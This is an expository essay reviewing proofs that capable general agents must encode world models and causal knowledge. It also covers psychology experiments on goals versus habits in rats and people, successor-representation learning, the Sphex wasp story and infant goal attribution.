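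An intervention changes a variable from outside, regardless of what its usual causes are doing. If an infection causes fever, a drug that lowers everyone's temperature intervenes on temperature without affecting the infection, whereas an antibiotic that ends the infection also ends the fever. Predicting this difference requires knowing which causes which, not only that fever and infection occur together. Researchers write do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable *X* to the value *x*. Richens and Everitt also allow interventions that depend on a variable's present value, such as turning every "yes" into a "no", and mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*.

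The theorem concerns an agent that knows which mixture is in force and always makes the best decision. For almost all environments, an outsider who saw those decisions and knew the payoffs could work out the whole causal model, meaning which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The model covers every variable that affects the payoff, even indirectly, including any that the agent never observes.

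The simplest case has two hidden variables and one yes-or-no decision. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who must decide whether to prescribe a painkiller but cannot observe whether patients have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the painkiller's net value is 4 for a patient with X alone, 2 for a patient with Y alone, and −2 for a patient with neither. An experimenter wants to know how many patients would have Y if somebody cured them all of X.

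The experimenter can find out by varying a mixture. With probability *q*, somebody cures every patient of X. Otherwise, somebody gives every patient X and removes Y. The doctor knows *q* but not which of the two has happened. When *q* is 0, the painkiller is worth 4 and the doctor prescribes it. As *q* rises it becomes less attractive, and suppose the doctor stops prescribing it at *q* = 0.8. At that point the two decisions must be equally good, so if B is the painkiller's average value to patients cured of X,

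0.8 × B + 0.2 × 4 = 0,

which makes B equal to −1. If a proportion *p* of those patients have Y, then 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −1, and *p* is 0.25.

Next, in this thought experiment, the experimenter gives everybody X and leaves Y alone. If the same method now shows that 60 per cent of patients have Y, then X must be a cause of Y. If the figure is still 25 per cent, the experimenter can intervene on Y instead and see whether X changes. Hospital records of who had which disease could be identical whether or not X causes Y. The general proof repeats this procedure for one variable after another, starting with those that affect the payoff directly and working back to their causes.

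If the agent's regret is at most δ instead of zero, the outsider recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model may miss weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find decisions with low regret after any such change.

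They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When that limit was 30 per cent of the difference in value between the two decisions, the procedure still identified the correct causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So even fairly careless decisions revealed most of the structure, at least in environments this small.

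The proof relies on several assumptions. The best decision has to depend on the environment, because if one decision were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing about what it knows. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. The proof also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, which may seem unrealistic but makes the result stronger. An agent that could cope without being told could also cope after being told, by ignoring the information, so any knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too.

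The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. A program that labels X-rays meets this assumption because the label doesn't change the patient's bones, but a heating controller doesn't, because it warms the room whose temperature it will measure next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result in 2025 to agents that take a sequence of decisions and whose actions change the environment.

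### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe its current state. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent's policy can depend on the goal and on everything that has happened so far.

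A goal may be a sequence, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and turning on the dishwasher immediately afterwards. It may also offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

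Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state has a certain result. The theorem is that the agent's choices determine an estimate of *p* with

error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *p* is 0.7, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.07. It applies to every action in every state, so the estimates together form a world model that could be used to simulate the environment. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. A failure rate of 0.9 raises the bound to about 0.2, but increasing the depth to 1,001 at that failure rate brings it back below 0.07.

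The bound is much less informative about rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times *p*. A competent agent may therefore treat an unlikely event as impossible without failing often enough for anyone to notice.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a cleaning robot has to push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push. An experimenter asks it to return to the door and push it ten times, closing it in between, and offers two ways to succeed. If the robot turns left first, the door must open at most *k* times. If it turns right first, the door must open more than *k* times. Its first move therefore shows which option it has chosen. The number of openings follows the binomial distribution, so an optimal robot chooses as follows.

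| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The robot switches at *k* = 7, so the experimenter can divide 7 by the ten pushes and estimate the probability as 0.7 without looking inside the robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and more pushes make the estimate more precise.

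The procedure here infers an agent's model from its behaviour and its goal. Planning instead works out what to do from a model and a goal, and a more familiar kind of inference works out a goal from behaviour and a model. Because the procedure takes the goal as given, it cannot also establish what the goal was. Richens and colleagues add a variant for agents with mistaken beliefs, which assumes only that an agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model. Under that assumption, one can use the same questions to find what the agent believes the probability to be, whether or not that belief is correct.

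Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no such model to be optimal at every goal it must reach in its next step. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Suppose a robot faces two doors that are equally likely to open. Either choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. The ten pushes are informative because the robot has to compare the chances of different totals, and those chances depend on the probability.

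They also tested the extraction on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals up to 50 steps deep, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the extraction still worked as long as they did well on average. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents. But the experiment is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one, because these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it.

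Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals. They argue from a more abstract version of the following case. Suppose a barometer's needle and the weather change together every morning. As long as nothing interferes with the barometer, an agent can plan for any goal using a table of how often each combination of needle position and weather follows each other combination. The table would be the same whether the weather moves the needle or the needle moves the weather. If someone glues the needle to "fair", only an agent that knows which causes which can tell whether it might still rain. Richens and colleagues' own theorem has little bearing on James's frog, which only ever wants air, but the result about interventions could apply to an agent with just one goal.

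### Agents that act at random or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can avoid revealing anything by choosing at random only if it fails rather often. In the test with the door, a robot that turned left or right at random would succeed half the time, whatever the value of *k*. The best possible robot succeeds at most twice as often, so the random robot has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on these goals, and its choices reveal nothing. A robot with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favour the better option whenever it is sufficiently better than the other, and an experimenter can see which one the robot favours by asking repeatedly.

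The bound for random policies is looser. For a probability of 0.7, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07. The error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

The same bound holds when the agent sees its surroundings only partly, or not at all. The goals have no deadline, so a blindfolded robot that wanders at random for long enough will reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires, even though it cannot tell when it is there. Its chance of success will be as high as that of a robot that can see. The only decision that matters is whether to turn left or right at the start, and to choose correctly the robot has to know how likely the door is to open.

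Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If they referred to what the agent observes, a completely blindfolded agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Penalising the agent for taking too long might also make the result false.

The blindfolded robot also helps show that these proofs rely on goals that are in effect bets on how the environment will behave. An agent that wins such bets as often as any agent could must know the probabilities involved. This argument is sound, but less surprising than the claim that anything able to pursue many goals needs a world model. The theorems guarantee less the more the goals resemble everyday tasks rather than questions about probabilities.

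Cifuentes partly answers this by using much simpler goals, though only for policies that do not randomise. The goal "at most seven openings in ten pushes" can be met by any of 968 different sequences of openings and failures. The new proof needs only two alternatives at a time. For instance, the robot may choose between the door opening ten times running, which has a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and the door staying shut for some number of pushes. It will prefer two failures running (0.09) to the ten openings, but it will prefer the ten openings to three failures running (0.027). Those two choices show that the probability of the door opening on a push is between about 0.70 and 0.75. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n* / *n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original general bound.

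### Environments that the agent must identify for itself

The theorem about interventions assumes that the agent is told which environment it is in. Yamin and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agent knows its goal but has to infer anything else from its experience. It stores some summary of its history in memory and chooses actions based only on that memory and its goal.

Suppose two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there. The theorem is that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that point must differ between them. If the memory were the same, the agent would choose each action with the same probability in both environments. No action is good in both, so in at least one of them it would choose badly at least half the time, and it would then do worse than we assumed.

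The theorem also gives a minimum for how much the agent's memory must differ between the two environments, measured by total variation distance. This distance is 0 if the contents of memory follow the same distribution in both environments and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The minimum is 1 minus a term for each environment, where each term is the agent's shortfall from the best possible score divided by the loss from a wrong action at the critical point. That loss counts for less if the agent might not reach the point, or reaches it so late that it has little weight in the score. For example, if the agent is certain to reach the point, a wrong action there lowers the score by 1, and the shortfall is 0.05 in each environment, the distance is at least 0.9. An observer who saw only the agent's memory could then correctly guess which of two equally likely environments it was in at least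 95 per cent of the time.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down, and the agent's goal is to reach the end of a specified arm. The "up" and "down" controls work as labelled in the normal environment but are swapped in the other, like the reversed wiring that made Dennett's thermostat fail. Nothing in the corridor shows which environment the agent is in.

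They trained several kinds of neural network, eight times each, for 5,000 episodes per run. A network without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. It could have reached 50 per cent by committing to either control, but training pushed it towards opposite choices at the fork, and it often stalled there until time ran out. A network that also received its last three steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two kinds with a longer, learned memory succeeded 75 and 78 per cent. A network without memory always succeeded when its input identified the environment.

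The learned-memory networks seem to have fallen short because such networks are hard to train. A network with the same kind of memory reached only 78 per cent even when it was told which environment it was in, so failure to identify the environment probably wasn't the cause.

The researchers then used a simple statistical classifier to try to identify the environment from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any network that had not been told which environment it was in. After a network had entered an arm and come back, the classifier's accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for the networks with memory, which could remember what their move had done, but stayed at 50 per cent for the one without.

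No kind of memory could have helped on the first visit. The agent has to make a move and see what happens, so it will sometimes lose a few steps compared with an agent that already has that information. In ForkWorld the loss is small, but if the wrong arm ended in a cliff, half of all first attempts would be fatal. Ashby's homeostat had the same limitation.

This result is close to Dennett's claim that a changed environment drives a rich device into a new and effective state, but the implication runs the other way. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent operates effectively after the change, its state must have changed. Their theorem does not guarantee that a rich device will succeed, so it is consistent with the example of the fish on the river bank, whose state changes dramatically but uselessly. The theorem also supports the other half of Dennett's constraint. An agent whose memory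 was frozen just after it discovered that the controls were swapped would go the wrong way in the normal environment.

The senses matter less in the theorem than in Dennett's account. An agent in ForkWorld perceives little more than its own position. At the fork, it could not work out what to do from any perception of its surroundings, so it needs a record of what its earlier move did. The memory also has to reflect only differences that matter to the choice of action. For example, the integral controller's running total differs between a mild day and a cold one, but not between an open window and a frost that require the same amount of heat.

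Such a memory may contain far less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode the effects of actions from memory only if the memory also holds enough information to predict the agent's prospects under a range of extra goals, chosen to test what each action does next. In ForkWorld, they trained a second network to predict the next state at the fork from an agent's memory and action. This reduced the error from 46 to 17 per cent for one kind of learned memory and from 48 to 28 per cent for the other, but did not reduce it for the network without memory.

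### Containing a model and using one

These proofs do not establish that a successful agent contains a model that it consults before acting, although the papers' titles can suggest this. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Even "learned", a word that both they and Richens and Everitt use, is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports, because an engineer could have written the same policy by hand and supplied all the knowledge in it.

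A robot could pass every test in the proof by looking up its answers in a table. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to find. With 50 pushes for each, an experimenter would need about 50 questions per probability, or 100,000 in all. Someone could store the best answer to each question in a table, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. The experimenter would extract an accurate world model from a robot that used this table, but the robot would never compute with the probability that the door opens. Similarly, station staff can announce departures from a railway timetable without working out how fast the trains run, although a passenger could work that out from the same timetable.

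The robot with the table would also fail if given a goal that was not in the table, even though its answers contain enough information to plan for that goal. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning some tasks could "in principle" supply the knowledge to perform many others. To perform them, a system also needs some process that uses this knowledge. Thobani's proposal that a genuine model must make predictions the system uses would exclude the table. Evidence of use has to come from elsewhere, such as studies that look for planning inside trained networks.

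The theorems do rule out a system that succeeds at all these goals without the information. For instance, a compact set of habits could not work everywhere by luck, because a system whose habits didn't reflect how likely the door was to open would lose the bets about it. When there are too many goals for any table, a world model is the obvious alternative, but the proofs do not show that it is the only one.

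### What a real agent has to pass

The proofs require success across extremely demanding families of environments and goals. In the theorem about interventions, the agent must do well after every combination of changes to every relevant variable. A yes-or-no variable allows four basic interventions: leaving it alone, setting it to "yes", setting it to "no", or reversing it. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations, not counting mixtures of them. No animal or machine is likely to have low regret in all of these, so the theorem in its strict form may not apply to any that exist.

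Weaker versions of these results probably apply more widely. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes needs correspondingly less causal knowledge, and a fairly accurate model could be recovered from the agents in the 2025 experiment even though they failed completely at some goals. But neither result shows how much of a model an agent needs to cope with a modest set of changes, such as a frog or a cleaning robot might face.

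A specialist can manage with much less. A robot that only has to clean one flat never has to bet on how many times a door will open. It may need to know only that pushing the door is usually worth the trouble, which is true whether the probability that it opens is 0.6 or 0.9. Simon's ant and Lorenz's ducks are specialists too, since each faces a limited range of problems for which a few rules are enough.

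Feedback can also let a system succeed with a less complete model. The agent in the theorem about interventions has to get its one decision right the first time. The integral controller and the homeostat had time to correct their mistakes, so their success without a model of the changes doesn't contradict the theorems.

### Intelligence without representation

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a view that seems to conflict with all this. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he held that the world is its own best model. An agent doesn't need an internal description of its surroundings, because it can look at them again whenever it has to act, and all intelligent behaviour can emerge from such loops of perception and action. The view is appealing partly because accurate models of the real world are very hard to learn, and an agent that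 depends on one can do no better than the model allows. Richens and colleagues concede that later systems have largely supported Brooks, since some without an explicit model generalise across a wide range of tasks. But they conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, so trying to avoid learning a model is futile.

The theorem refutes only part of Brooks's view. It contradicts the claim that a general agent can do without detailed information about how the world works, at least for agents that must handle long and varied goals without practice. His recommendation that engineers not build a separate component to describe the world is compatible with the theorem, which allows the information to be spread through a policy in any form. A robot made entirely of loops between perception and action could satisfy the theorem if its loops were good enough.

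The theorem also shows when looking at the world again can't replace stored knowledge. A robot can see that a door is shut, so it needs no internal record of that fact. It can't see that the door would open seven times in ten, because that concerns pushes it has not yet made. The robot may still be able to use the world as its model if it can push the door and see what happens. But if it has to choose beforehand between pushing the door and taking a longer route, it must already know something about the odds.

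## Experiments with animals and people

The proofs about agents take the goal as given. An experimenter watching a hungry rat press a lever can't, because the rat may be pressing to get food or may just have formed a habit of pressing whenever it is in that box. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes, so psychologists change one thing and see whether the pressing changes too.

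### Spoiling the food

In an outcome devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), for example, researchers gave rats 15 grams of pellets in a separate cage for half an hour and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They did this over three days. Other rats received a harmless salt solution after eating. Each rat could then press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

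Withholding the pellets matters because, if pressing still produced pellets that disgusted the rat, it could learn on the spot to press less, even if it had never known what pressing was for. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that devaluation should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces pellets and bases its decision to press on how much it now wants them. They call behaviour that meets both conditions goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, they call the behaviour a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger it automatically.

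A rat might press a lever less simply because it has recently been ill. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave every rat two foods, one that it earned by pressing and another that arrived whatever it did. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. The rats had received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less, although later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Illness in general can't explain the difference, so the rats must have known which food the lever produced.

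Christopher Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been devalued. The usual explanation, which de Wit and colleagues describe, is that two systems compete to control behaviour, and that repetition gradually strengthens the one that links a situation directly to a movement. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair one system without the other, which supports the idea that there are two.

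The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as it was and changes what pressing does. Suppose that a rat has a 10 per cent chance of a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with the same probability in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. One can measure how much pressing helps by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press),

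which has fallen from 0.1 to zero. A rat that presses in order to get food has no further reason to press, while a rat with a habit should continue. In the harsher version that Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe, pressing prevents the reward, so ΔP becomes −0.1. Because food keeps arriving in these tests, the rat can learn from it as the test goes on, so they show less cleanly than devaluation what the rat knew beforehand.

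Contingency degradation gives the rat a new environment in the sense used so far, since the same action has a different effect. Devaluation is harder to classify because it depends on what the rat's goal was. If the goal was sugar pellets, the experimenter has changed the goal. If it was food that agrees with the rat, the goal is the same and the environment has changed, because eating the pellets now leads to illness. Either way, a rat that stops pressing shows that the prospect of food was controlling its behaviour. A rat that continues may still want food as much as any other rat, but its pressing no longer depends on that goal.

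### Trying to give people habits

Psychologists expected the same shift from goals to habits in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 31 volunteers who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. After training, each volunteer ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

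De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect, using various tasks.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | removing one earpiece |
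| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | announcing that some coins now lost points |
| Sweets and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | eating one snack until full |
| Sweets and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | eating one snack until full |

People adjusted well in all five experiments. In the first, they reduced their responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist that could still receive shocks. Longer training did not reliably make them less flexible in any of the experiments. The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure with more people, and in each the data favoured the hypothesis that longer training made no difference to flexibility by a factor of nearly four.

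These failures don't prove that people are immune to habits. Three days may be too short, since one diary study found that a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form. The tasks also differed from the original rat experiments, which used one lever and one food. De Wit and colleagues cite evidence that rats remain goal-directed even after extensive training if they could choose among responses while learning. This fits Ngo's suggestion that inflexible systems tend to develop where a single plan is usually enough.

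The original result may also have a flaw. Tricomi and colleagues told people at the start of the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, but the three-day group had heard it two days earlier and may have forgotten it.

Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, using a brain scanner, also tried to repeat the experiment and found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after the devaluation, however little they had trained. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day, so longer training could not add anything.

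Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew nobody would make them eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later. Others might have thought a high total would look good, or pressed out of boredom. All of them would be pursuing a goal, but not the one the experimenters had in mind.

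To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and then announced that any further gold would reduce a participant's earnings. They measured flexibility by

(change in pressing for diamonds) − (change in pressing for gold).

Someone who pressed three times a second for both diamonds and gold before the announcement, and then slowed to 0.5 times a second for gold only, would score 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5. Someone who ignored the announcement would score zero. A statistical analysis placed 71 of the 107 students in a clearly flexible group, and most of the other 36 also scored above zero. Overtraining did not make people more habitual. The flexible group included 40 of the 52 students who trained for three days, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. The extra practice may have left students less confused about the task.

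The students who disliked the gold most after the announcement also tended to change their behaviour most. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar relationships when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, so how much people still liked the reward accounts for only a small part of the differences in behaviour. Announcing a loss may also encourage people to think about what they are doing, which could override a habit that satiation would have revealed. De Wit and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiment with coins.

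*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the task from the laboratory to a game on people's phones, and there, as expected, longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation in at least one experiment. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. Repetition alone therefore doesn't determine whether a person forms a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe experiments in which people showed habits when they had to respond very quickly, while the same people acted according to their goals when they had longer to prepare.

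Failing a devaluation test could therefore mean that a habit is strong, that the ability to control it is weak, or that the person still wants the outcome. De Wit and colleagues think weak control may explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often fail such tests, though researchers had taken those failures as evidence of strong habits. Passing is easier to interpret, as long as the test gave no opportunity to relearn.

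Habits outside the laboratory can also disappear when the surroundings change. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. An experimenter who tested them only in the meeting room might have concluded that they ate popcorn for its taste.

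### Blocked paths and changed routes

In *Studies in Spatial Learning*, Edward Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) blocked rats' route to food, rather than spoiling the food, to test whether the rats could find another way to it. The rats first learned to cross a round table and follow a winding alley to the food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added 18 straight paths leading out from the table in different directions. After exploring the beginnings of several paths, 36 per cent of the rats chose one that ended close to where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random, about 6 per cent would have taken that path.

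This resembles James's Romeo more than his iron filings, because the rats gave up the route they had learned and took one they had never used. It is less clear whether they had a map of the room. A lamp had stood near the food during training, and a rat that headed for the light would have chosen much the same path. Also, nearly two-thirds of the rats chose other paths.

Tolman and his colleagues used a cross-shaped maze to compare learning a place with learning a turn. They started each rat from one end on some trials and from the opposite end on others. Eight rats always found food in the same place, so they had to turn right from one end and left from the other. Another eight always found it by making the same turn, which led to a different place from each end. All the rats in the place group learned within eight trials, while five in the turning group had still not learned after 72. Frank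 Restle later argued that neither kind of learning is always easier, and that the result depends on which cues the room provides. Learning a place helps a rat cope with a new starting point, but would not by itself help if someone moved a wall.

Reinforcement learning describes more exactly what such an animal would need. A model-free learner stores how well each action has worked, but not what the action leads to. According to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026), model-free methods usually find a good policy but need a lot of experience, and must relearn the policy when the environment starts to work differently. A model-based learner stores where each action leads and what it will find there, and uses this to work out an action's value when it has to choose.

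Suppose a visitor to a house can take either of two doors. The left door leads to a hall, and the hall leads to an attic containing £10. The right door leads to a landing, and the landing leads to a cellar containing £1. After the visitor has learned this, someone makes one of two changes:

- The rewards change places, so the attic now contains £1 and the cellar £10.
- The routes change, so the hall now leads to the cellar and the landing to the attic, while the money stays where it was.

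The visitor discovers the change by starting several times from the hall and the landing, without using either door. When the visitor returns to the front of the house, the right door is now the better choice in both cases.

A model-free learner still has a value of 10 stored for the left door and 1 for the right. Its experience in the hall and on the landing has changed the values of those two places but not of the doors, so it goes left. A model-based learner traces each route again and goes right. Between these two is a learner that uses what researchers call a successor representation. For each state *s*, it stores how much time it can expect to spend in every later state *s′*, counting the distant future for less. If M(*s*, *s′*) is that expected time and R(*s′*) is the reward in each state, then the value of *s* is

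V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) R(*s′*).

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this to show how a fairly simple learning process could produce choices that look model-based. If we ignore the discount for time, the learner in the house stores that the left door leads to one visit to the attic and none to the cellar. When the rewards change places, it multiplies the stored visit counts by the new rewards and gets 1 for the left door and 10 for the right, so it chooses correctly. When the routes change, it still predicts that the left door leads to the attic, so it goes the wrong way.

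| Learner | After the rewards change | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right | left (wrong) |
| Model-based | right | right |

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran experiments with this structure on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a task. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. They then saw new sequences that began with the second picture, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and finally chose between the two original starting pictures. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that the researchers called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

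The finding shows why changes in value and changes in the environment need separate tests. A person could pass every devaluation test, and so count as goal-directed by the usual standard, while relying on outdated predictions about what their actions lead to.

However, it does not establish that people use a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a related task. It also simulates a model-based learner that updates its beliefs about rewards faster than its beliefs about routes. At each observation, this learner corrects 90 per cent of the error in its reward estimate but only 30 per cent of the error in its transition estimate.

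In the house, one visit to each room after the rewards changed would bring the learner's estimates to £1.90 for the attic and £9.10 for the cellar, so it would choose the right door immediately. If the routes changed instead, then after one observation of each the learner would still think that the hall probably led to the attic. The left door would seem worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = £7.30, and the right door £3.70. The right door would look slightly better only after a second observation, at £5.59 against £5.41. A person who behaved like this would have a complete model but be slow to revise part of it. More practice with the changed routes should help such a learner, but it should not help one that changes its predictions about the doors only when it goes through them.

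The evidence only partly supports identifying model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed action. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better after devaluation, but model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the experiment with the phone game, model-free learning was, if anything, associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habit.

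### The wasp at its burrow

For decades, the standard example of an animal that only seems to have a goal was a digger wasp, Sphex. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the best-known version of the story, this happened forty times in a row. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

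Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the forty repetitions to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on another species, and their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. A 1931 popular science book reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in one paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who probably took the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result, and cognitive scientists copied his version.

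The most careful test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times, each time to a different position around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey straight in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Many wasps are very persistent, but the forty repetitions are not typical of digger wasps.

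A wasp that repeats the visit may still be pursuing her goal, since she fetches back the prey her young need every time. Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. Such a wasp can skip the visit only if she learns another way of turning. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly useful, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. The repeated visits may therefore reflect a limit on the wasp's competence, or a sensible precaution, as easily as the absence of a goal.

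The same insects can be flexible in other parts of the task. G. P. Baerends studied a species that looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. He changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that the wasp inspects the larva and the remaining food, and that what she finds affects how much she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times when she let go of it to turn round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. Testing one small movement, even forty times, is poor evidence about whether the animal as a whole generalises.

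### What infants expect of a goal

Keijzer suspects that people repeat the wasp story partly because it plays on an automatic human tendency to distinguish agents from other things. The wasp looks like an agent until the experimenter moves the cricket. Experiments on infants suggest that people start to see goals in behaviour very early in life, and that the efficiency of the behaviour strongly influences whether they do.

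In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely and colleagues reported that 12-month-olds can identify an agent's goal from how it moves. Csibra describes the experiment, and a later one with younger infants, in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest beside another ball. Once they had lost interest, the researchers removed the obstacle and showed two new films. In one, the ball made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the second ball.

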